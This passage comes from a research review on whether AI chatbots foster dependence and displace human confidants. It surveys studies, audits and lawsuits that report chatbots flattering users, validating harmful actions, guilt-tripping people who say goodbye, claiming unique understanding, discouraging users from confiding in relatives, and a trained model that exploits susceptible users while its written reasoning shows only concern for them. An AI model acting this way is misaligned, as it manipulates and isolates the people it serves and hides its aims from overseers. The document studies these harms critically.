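Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for users, so a developer who read the reasoning for signs of bad intent would mostly have found expressions of concern for them. The researchers warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

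### What simulated users cannot prove

The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies, a model trained with an ordinary method can learn to identify and exploit them. It can't show how many real people give such ratings, because the researchers decided in advance how their simulated users would respond. They concede that the feedback in the advice task was unrealistic. They also cite a study with human raters, by Wen and others, in which training made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general mechanism, though the stakes were lower and there was no emotional bond.

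The reward was also a rating, whereas the worry about dependence concerns return visits. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model didn't become noticeably more harmful than with short ones. They could not have trained a policy like Hold, which earns its reward over months. They expect long-horizon manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

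### Selecting replies for continued use in a live app

Chai worked with real users and their return visits. In one version of its predictor, Chai counted a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least two more messages.

People talked longer when Chai selected more strongly for continued conversation. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the predictor's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without the predictor, though part of this came from letting it read more of each conversation. Choosing among eight draft replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%.

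The gap in retention between users with a predictor and users without one kept widening during the thirty-day test, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of days. By day 30, the combined predictor's gain was 5.6 percentage points larger than that of the predictor trained on rejected replies, but each gain had a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference could be chance.

The results also suggest some caution in applying the findings from simulated users to continued use. Chai's users rated replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A predictor trained to pick out four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to pick out replies with at least three stars, which mainly meant avoiding bad ones, lengthened them by 9.8%. So the replies people rate most highly aren't necessarily the ones that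 keep them talking, and a model trained on return visits might learn different habits from one trained on ratings.

None of this shows what the winning replies were like. A joke would count the same as a remark that made it awkward to leave, as long as the user wrote back. Some of what keeps people talking, such as the speed of replies, has nothing to do with attachment. Adding a one-second delay to the chatbot's replies shortened conversations by 3%.

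Chai left the chatbot itself unchanged, but the researchers said they hoped to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the predictor on the latest conversations. This is close to the cycle that Williams and colleagues simulated, and it would let the chatbot develop behaviors it didn't start with.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came closer to a real-world version of the experiment with simulated users, because its training reward included real users' ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. If a user described a quarrel with her brother, the model might have strongly supported her side.

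OpenAI says its main reward signal had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened that signal's influence. The other changes included updates to how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's launch process included neither a test for flattery nor the company's existing research on emotional reliance.

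This is good evidence that ratings from real users can help push a widely used assistant in a harmful direction. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its account as an early assessment. The company hasn't said how much weight it gave each signal or what the main signal measured. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people came back more often to the flattering version, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the usage figures from its A/B test. It also hasn't said whether the update made ChatGPT less likely to suggest talking to someone else, which would be the most direct sign of holding users.

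OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Fortune (2026) later reported that the company would retire GPT-4o altogether that February, having backed down once before. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some complained that its successor was colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. The decision shows that OpenAI will risk losing some devoted users. But they accounted for only a tiny share of ChatGPT's daily use, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company weighs return visits by everyone else.

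### Whether it pays to hold someone at the door

Attempts to hold a user are easiest to recognise when the user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* because a company that wants longer sessions has most to gain then. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion app and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

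In five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, and it produced no manipulative replies.

The difference between Flourish and the other five apps fits the argument about incentives, but Chai's result fits it less well. A predictor of continued conversation like Chai's should favour this sort of reply to a goodbye, yet Chai's app had the lowest rate of the five. The audit took place about two years after Chai's paper, and the company may have changed its methods by then.

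De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. They could also come from fiction. Chai trained its 2023 chatbot on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland, and characters in novels sometimes plead with each other not to leave.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, with a more neutral goodbye in place of the warm one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

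| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
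| Saying that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye. The reply that hinted at something more to say worked best, and equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. People stayed out of curiosity or, with some of the other replies, to object, but they didn't report enjoying the conversation more. Among those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one person who offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

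The gains were small, at most about 80 seconds, and the participants were paid to take part. Most real conversations also give an app no goodbye to respond to. In three sets of them, between 11.5% and 23.2% included one, though the share was higher in longer conversations. The experiments measured how much longer people stayed in a single conversation, so they can't show whether people would come back the next day or grow more dependent.

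Because of this backlash, a company that cared about keeping its customers would have reason to avoid the crudest tactics, while one that counted only messages would gain from all five. But the tactic that produced the most messages caused no detectable increase in people's intention to leave. If these intentions are any guide, a longer horizon would push a model towards manipulation that users don't mind or don't notice, without necessarily getting rid of manipulation. They are only a rough guide, since people formed them after reading a few lines from an imaginary app.

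### Romantic messages in long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chats showed signs of delusion and who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for features such as delusional thinking, romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

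They then estimated how many more messages would follow each one. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

It would be natural to conclude that chatbots use romance to keep people talking, and the finding is consistent with that. But the calculation would give a similar result if romance had no effect on length. Suppose a conversation has L messages, and a given message comes a fraction p of the way through. The number of messages left is then

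(1 − p) × L

Moore and colleagues adjusted for a message's relative position in the conversation (p), so they were mostly comparing the lengths of whole conversations (L). If people who engage in romantic role play tend to have long conversations anyway, a romantic message halfway through will have many messages after it, even if it did nothing to prolong the conversation. They recognise that such topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy engagement.

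Users also raised the subject themselves. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages. A model that had learned to play along with people would do this even without a reward for longer conversations. And even if the chatbot's declarations did lengthen conversations, that wouldn't show that training had selected them for that effect. To show that, researchers would need to compare versions of a model trained with and without the reward.

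The logs do contain serious failures to direct users to help, whatever the cause. In 69 messages, users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. But the 19 participants came forward because something had gone wrong, so their experience can't show how often this happens to other users.

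### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If companies don't publish their training rewards, researchers might try to infer them from what a chatbot does. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, applied a method called inverse reinforcement learning to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress about an outside event or help-seeking, and chatbots' replies into seven kinds, such as advice or follow-up questions. The method then looks for a set of rewards that would make the observed replies sensible. It assumes that the probability of reply a in state s follows

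π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

where Q is the long-run value of that reply under the inferred rewards. If asking a question has a value one point higher than giving advice, for example, the chatbot asks a question about 2.7 times as often.

GPT-4.1 tended to give advice to people in emotional distress, while Replika tended to ask them questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data combined many different characters.

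The researchers also had data from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, with the model remembering earlier sessions. When people expressed inner distress, the share of replies that were follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The share that set boundaries, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Most of that rise came from setting boundaries, and over a third from referral.

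A model that had learned to hold users should do the opposite, asking more questions and referring them elsewhere less often as the relationship develops. So this result counts against the idea that all assistants learn to do this. But when people who already felt a strong bond with AI companions asked GPT-4.1 for help, it gave them more warmth and less advice than it gave other users, which points the other way. Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The study also ran GPT-4.1 with minimal instructions, so ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and features, might behave differently.

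The fall in follow-up questions is hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues regard it as a failure because, in their view, questions help distressed people think through their problems, and the model was gradually disengaging. But OpenAI's testers objected to HH partly because it was too eager to keep conversations going. A follow-up question can be good care or a way of getting another message, and a transcript often won't show which.

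For the same reason, the method can't identify what a company rewarded. A model trained on therapists' judgments might ask the same questions as one trained on message counts. Chu and colleagues say that they can't recover a training objective from transcripts. Their model also predicted replies about as well overall as a simple count of how often each kind of reply followed each kind of message, though it did better in rare situations. Its results are best read as a description of how the chatbots behave.

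### Where the chain is incomplete

The evidence is fairly good for three separate claims. Training on users' ratings can produce manipulation aimed at a susceptible minority, at least in simulation. Selecting replies for continued use raised retention in a real app. Manipulative replies can keep people in a conversation they have tried to end. It is an inference that companies' use of such rewards produced the manipulation found in their apps, and also that a model would learn to make people dependent over weeks or months.

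None of these studies trained a model on return visits and then checked whether it stopped suggesting that users turn to other people. A company could train two copies of an assistant, one with a reward for continued use and one without, give them to similar users for several months, and compare how often each made a referral when one would have helped. Without such a comparison, the inference that this reward teaches models to hold users is more plausible for companion apps, where holding behaviour is already common, than for general-purpose assistants, where GPT-4.1's growing use of referral is evidence against it.

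## Constant validation and the competition with human confidants

An assistant could suggest talking to a friend or relative in every conversation and still make people less inclined to do so. Suppose the woman who has quarrelled with her brother writes at two in the morning and gets a sympathetic reply that takes her side and suggests talking to her sister. But her sister is asleep, will want to talk about her own week first, and thinks the woman was partly to blame. After a month of replies that take no effort to get and always support her, calling her sister seems like hard work, even though her sister is as kind and blunt as before.

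The woman skipped the call about their mother's tablets because she needed only a fact. Now she wants to be understood, something people usually get from those close to them. Shen and colleagues describe a similar attraction among people who called themselves addicted to chatbots. They call it the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with minimal effort.

### Feelings, judgements and actions

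Suppose the woman writes that her brother missed their mother's appointment again, so she called him a useless son and hung up. The assistant might reply in one of three ways.

| Reply | What it approves |
|---|---|
| "You've carried this for months. Of course you were furious." | Her feeling |
| "Of course you were furious. He leaves it to you because he's selfish." | Her feeling and her judgement of him |
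| "Of course you were furious. He's selfish, and you were right to hang up. Let him ring you." | Her feeling, her judgement and her action |

The assistant can approve her feeling without knowing the facts, since she is angry whoever was at fault. To approve her judgement, it would need to know why her brother missed the appointment, and it has heard only her side. To approve the action, it would also need some idea of how a month of silence would affect the family. A good friend often accepts the feeling and questions the rest, perhaps by mentioning that her brother had just worked a night shift.

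Unconditional validation means approving all three, whatever their merits. Researchers often call it sycophancy, though that word also covers agreeing with false statements. An assistant can validate a user while contradicting them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you".

### How often chatbots take the user's side

That last example comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, thousands of messages about things people had done or planned to do. They measured the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that took an explicit position.

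The paper's main result is that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. For general requests for advice, humans endorsed users 39% of the time and the models' average was "48% higher". This could mean 48 percentage points higher, which would put the models at 87%, or proportionally higher, which would put them at 58%. The labels on the paper's charts suggest percentage points.

A second set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster, so the human endorsement rate was 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In a separate set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a position. The median model took a position on 1,432 of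 6,560 such statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

Approval given this freely carries little information. If the woman asks whether she was in the right, a reply that says yes should change her odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of approval if she was right) / (chance of approval if she was wrong)

If the Reddit verdicts are correct, the lower number is 0.51. Even if a model approved of everyone who was in the right, its approval could therefore at most double the odds that she was in the right. If she started out 50% sure that she was, its approval should make her at most 66% sure, and approval from an assistant that always approves should leave her at 50%.

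In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng objects that highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues defend the comparison with strangers because people often treat an assistant as a neutral outsider, but they leave open how friends and relatives would compare. This matters here because the woman is choosing between the assistant and her sister, who may be more partial than a crowd of voters.

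### What approval does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how endorsement affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants in all three experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

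| Experiment | People | Change in feeling in the right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, in which half of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had been criticised.

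Nobody in these experiments received a neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference in people's willingness to apologise came from endorsement lowering it and how much from criticism raising it. The effects were also smallest for real quarrels, the case closest to ordinary use.

A warm tone made no significant difference to either outcome, so the effect came from the reply's approval of the action. This supports separating kindness about a feeling from agreement about what to do. Labeling the reply as coming from an AI or a person made no significant difference either, which suggests that a flattering friend would do similar damage, though few friends are available every night.

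Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The woman could read a dozen of them and find no criticism of her brother and little mention of him.

### Why users' preference misleads developers

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted them more. In the live conversations, they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Some called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair". According to Stanford (2026), users could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable, partly because it rarely said outright that they were right. For example, when a user asked about having lied to a girlfriend for two years by claiming to be unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with good intentions.

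If a company tested the two versions against each other, the one that left people less willing to apologise would get higher ratings, more trust and more expected return visits. Another measure of satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem because, like Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, people give their ratings after the system has changed their minds. The company also wouldn't collect a rating from the brother, who might have received an apology.

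Meng accordingly calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of rewards based on what users prefer, and OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well in its A/B test. But people easily prefer flattery when the only alternative is criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) offered a wider choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o and pick one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that followed the majority would also give flattery to the nearly half who chose another version.

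### How a friend comes to seem costly

The same paper directly tests whether flattery changes how people see their confidants. In one experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally consult about a personal problem, then discussed the problem with a flattering or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but they followed a single conversation.

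The main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People normally prefer to take such matters to friends and family, and the flattering AI narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale compared with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions was also lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

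Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to comparison between the AI and other people. The flattery group did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they felt nearly as well understood by the AI. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and its size statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the trial's main results, because participants were randomly assigned to an AI but not to a gap size.

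The trial found no significant difference in time spent with other people, so it did not detect displacement. Mild disappointment may take longer than three weeks to change whom people see, or people may keep seeing friends who disappoint them slightly. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, to bring out the difference between flattery and neutrality, so everyday use probably has weaker effects.

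In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had talked to the flattering AI about a conflict did not blame the other person more after one conversation than those who had talked to the neutral AI. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but the result gives some reason to think that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

### Warmth that brings agreement with it

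Training a chatbot to be friendly might also make it agree with users when it shouldn't. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes training five models on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points.

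Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies mostly kept their accuracy, so the fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the warm models' errors. The researchers suspect that warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction in human writing, and that models learn the two together. Cheng and colleagues found a warm tone harmless when the content stayed fixed, but this experiment suggests that training for the tone can change the content. The experiment did not reward models for continued use, and most of its test questions had one correct answer, which advice about a brother usually does not have.

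### What a friend cannot match and an assistant cannot supply

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* proposes that AI companions are "hyper" attachment objects, which provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine features that other figures offer separately. A dog is always there and never judges, but it can't tell its owner that her anger makes sense. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't write back. A sister can answer, sympathise and approve, but she isn't always available and she may judge. The paper ranks companions above people on constant availability and freedom from judgement.

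The comparison with human confidants depends on how AI companions appear to users, who may only imagine the empathy. A general-purpose assistant that never claims to have feelings lacks some of a companion's features, but it can still be available at two in the morning and agree with everything the user says.

The paper also calls companions reciprocal, but only in the sense that they respond to what a person does. Reciprocity ordinarily means giving as well as receiving. The sister listens tonight, and on Friday the woman drives her to the airport. An assistant needs no favors in return, which makes it easy to confide in but gives the woman no chance to be of use to anyone. Companions that act as if they have needs can imitate this exchange. The paper predicts that people who respond to those needs with care will have less care left for other people, though no experiment has yet tested the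 prediction.

The sister also has to live with the outcome. If the woman stops speaking to their brother, the sister will have to split Christmas between two houses, so she has reason to say something unwelcome now. The social psychologist Anat Perry calls such responses social friction. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Even a stranger may offer something that a chatbot lacks. In one trial, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot.

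### When people need approval

Recommending friction is easier when people have kind relatives. A woman whose mother has mocked her since childhood has had plenty of disagreement and may never have heard that her feelings were reasonable. People are more likely to become attached to objects and other substitutes when those close to them don't make them feel secure. Validation is also an ordinary part of good therapy and often helps a client tolerate a challenge later in the session. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* recommends that designers keep validation but remove appeals to guilt and simulated distress.

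This is a good argument for validating feelings. It also supports endorsing some judgements, since someone whose father hits her needs to hear that he is in the wrong. But an assistant that approved unconditionally would tell the father, if he used it, that she had provoked him. Its approval is useful to her only if it depends on what happened. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

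The appeal of constant approval may also fade. In the three-week trial, people's mood after conversations and their certainty about their own views stayed level or declined slightly. But they felt increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version than with the neutral one, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. People may also keep using an AI after its appeal fades. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI became less appealing while people's intention to seek AI companionship grew.

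## Isolation in abusive relationships and high-demand groups as a comparison

People who control others often begin by cutting them off from anyone who could offer a second opinion. A controlling husband might tell his wife that her sister has always looked down on her, and sulk whenever the two of them speak. High-demand groups, which claim much of their members' time, money and loyalty and which critics often call cults, do something similar. A month of easy approval from a chatbot may also leave a woman less inclined to call her sister. If chatbots do draw people away from their confidants, the research on controlling partners and groups might help explain how.

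### Prisoners, partners and members

Some of this research began with the Korean War. Albert Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) drew on interviews with American airmen held by Chinese forces. About half of the 235 who returned had faced attempts to extract a false confession.

Biderman identified eight methods the captors used to gain compliance, and listed isolation first. Isolation removed the social support that helped a prisoner resist, made him intensely concerned with himself, and left him dependent on his interrogator. The second method was "monopolization of perception". Captors used darkness, bare rooms or restricted movement to remove anything that competed with them for the prisoner's attention. The others were exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, degradation and the enforcement of petty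 rules. Biderman left torture off the list because he thought it neither necessary nor particularly effective.

In *Coercive Control* (2007), the American sociologist Evan Stark argued that domestic abuse is often less a series of assaults than a continuing loss of liberty. An abuser may cut his partner off from friends and family, watch her movements, ration her money and set rules for how she cooks or dresses. Violence, or the fear of it, helps enforce the rules.

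For high-demand groups, the best-known account is by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through "thought reform" in China. His 1961 book gives eight criteria for recognising it. The closest to isolation is milieu control, in which a group controls what its members hear from outside and eventually what they allow themselves to think. The others include compulsory confession, jargon that cuts off argument, and a doctrine that overrides members' own experience. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who became a counsellor, later grouped such practices under control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion (the BITE model). Counsellors and former members use BITE widely, but few independent researchers have tested it, and Hassan's doctoral research is the main attempt to validate it statistically.

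Scholars have disagreed about "brainwashing" from the start. Biderman said his most striking finding was that the methods were not new, since police and inquisitors had used them for centuries. None of the few airmen who received the full treatment behaved entirely as their captors wanted. Harold Wolff and Lawrence Hinkle reached similar conclusions for the CIA in 1956. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, they judged prolonged isolation very effective but found that drugs and hypnosis played no significant role. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, from the same period, criticized the use of the word for everything from mass education to interrogation.

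The argument resumed over new religious movements. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that most people who attended the Unification Church's workshops in Britain never joined. In 1987, the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on cults' methods of persuasion, saying that the report lacked scientific rigour. Both are evidence against the idea that a skilled group can implant beliefs in anyone. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the comparison with chatbots relies on, which is that people find it harder to resist pressure when they have nobody else to talk to.

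### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The Raines' complaint alleges that when Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side of Adam he was allowed to see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Adam it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother about his pain. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

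Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, four by families of people who had died and three by users who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. In a motion asking for one judge to handle all eight cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. They point to its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery, insistence on continuing conversations, and round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the motion, cautions that the motion is a partisan presentation.

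The features on the lawyers' list fit the arguments from convenience and validation better than they fit the behavior of an abusive husband, since none requires ChatGPT to criticize anyone. The lawyers also say that all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025, the month an update made the model more flattering. That update was short-lived, so it can't fully explain harms that began later.

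Two other suits make a more extreme allegation that ChatGPT turned someone against a relative. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his friends were trying to kill him and his mother was spying on him. The estate's complaint describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", so selection may be part of the explanation even if the allegations are true. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside a state suit for Adams's estate. He was deciding only whether the suits overlapped too much, and did not rule on what ChatGPT had done.

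The state cases are also at an early stage. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the eight cases and four later ones, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The next month, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported that California's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate a first ten. Others have sued since, including the mother in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

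Coordination determines how the courts will manage the cases but does not decide their merits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict products liability applies to a chatbot. The negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation. An earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, might have answered some of these questions, but it settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

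### Five tactics and their possible counterparts

Moore and colleagues looked for one of these tactics in chat logs from 19 people. Their software flagged messages in which a chatbot compared itself favourably with other people, in terms such as "Even if no one else listens". On average, it flagged 7.7% of a participant's chatbot messages, and 17 of the 19 logs had at least five. The researchers checked 11 flagged messages by hand and agreed with the software on 7. If that proportion held throughout, the true average would be nearer 5%, though 11 messages are too few for a firm correction.

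| Tactic | Use by a controlling person or group | Possible chatbot counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparaging relatives | "Your sister has always been jealous of you" | Portraying relatives as hostile or unable to understand | Alleged by Soelberg's estate; reported by some users of companion apps |
| Claiming unique understanding | "Nobody knows you as I do" | Saying it understands the user better than anyone else | Found in the logs studied by Moore and colleagues; alleged by the Raines |
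| Urging secrecy | Forbidding talk with outsiders | Advising the user not to confide in a relative | Alleged by the Raines |
| Guilt at departure | Sulking, or calling a member who leaves a traitor | Complaining when the user says goodbye | Found in companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues |
| Filling all free time | Scheduling every evening and weekend | Prompting another turn whenever the user might stop | Alleged in the motion to coordinate the cases |

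The evidence is strongest for guilt when users leave, because researchers looked for it in apps they had chosen beforehand. The evidence for secrecy is the weakest because it comes from one side's account of a disputed case.

The logs also include a case that resembles milieu control. A user who believed that AI was sentient showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A friend's objection could then look like part of the effort to suppress it. Moore and colleagues' software flagged dismissals of evidence in most of the logs, but in the sample they checked by hand, none of the flagged dismissals was accepted by a majority of raters, so the individual case is better evidence than the count.

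The complaints and logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do any of this, because lawyers choose the exchanges that help their clients, and Moore and colleagues recruited people who said they had been harmed. ChatGPT handles 2.6 billion messages a day, so even if only one reply in a million were disparaging, there would be about 2,600 a day, more than enough to supply every example in the complaints.

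Repeated claims of unique understanding within one person's log are more informative. If one reply in a million made such a claim, someone who received 20,000 replies would see 0.02 of them on average, so five would be extremely unlikely by chance. The repetition therefore suggests that something about these conversations made such claims common, perhaps the users' own romantic or mystical messages.

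### What the comparison gets wrong

The captured airmen Biderman studied could not leave. A woman with a controlling husband may be able to, but she risks violence or the loss of her home and children. Someone using an assistant can close the application, call her sister and come back the next day without being punished. The assistant doesn't control her money or check where she has been. Even when a companion app shows messages urging a user to stay, it can't force her to.

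People who control others also tend to mix cruelty with kindness. In Biderman's account, occasional favours gave a prisoner a reason to comply and stopped him from getting used to hardship. The favours worked because the captors had caused the hardship. A flattering assistant is pleasant nearly all the time, so any hold it has on a user must come from its appeal.

Captors and high-demand groups also usually have a settled aim. Biderman described confession as a kind of teaching, in which a prisoner had to guess which story would fit his captors' fixed view of the world. A sect wouldn't last long if it agreed with every recruit's private doctrine, but the chatbots in the logs mostly elaborated on whatever the user brought. One user believed he had invented faster-than-light travel, another believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and a third was writing scripture.

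An assistant can help someone escape isolation. A wife who has lost touch with her friends might describe her husband's rules to an assistant and learn for the first time that other people would find them alarming. She can safely use the assistant for a second opinion only if her husband doesn't read her chat history.

What may carry over is the loss of outside checks on a single source of advice. Suppose the woman wrongly comes to believe that her brother is stealing from their mother. If she confides in *n* people, and each independently has a chance *q* of challenging the belief, the chance that at least one of them does is

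1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each confidant has a 40% chance of objecting (q = 0.4), four give her an 87% chance of hearing an objection, while one gives her 40%. With only one, her mistake is more likely to go unchallenged even if that confidant is not malicious. Her chance of hearing an objection falls further, to 10%, if that confidant is a flattering assistant that would challenge her only one time in ten.

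The formula also explains how someone can be isolated within a large group. A hundred members who take their opinions from the same leader don't provide a hundred independent checks. Biderman accordingly listed "group isolation" as a form of his first method. Asking the same assistant on ten nights has a similar weakness, because its answers are likely to have the same faults.

### Whether isolation needs an isolator

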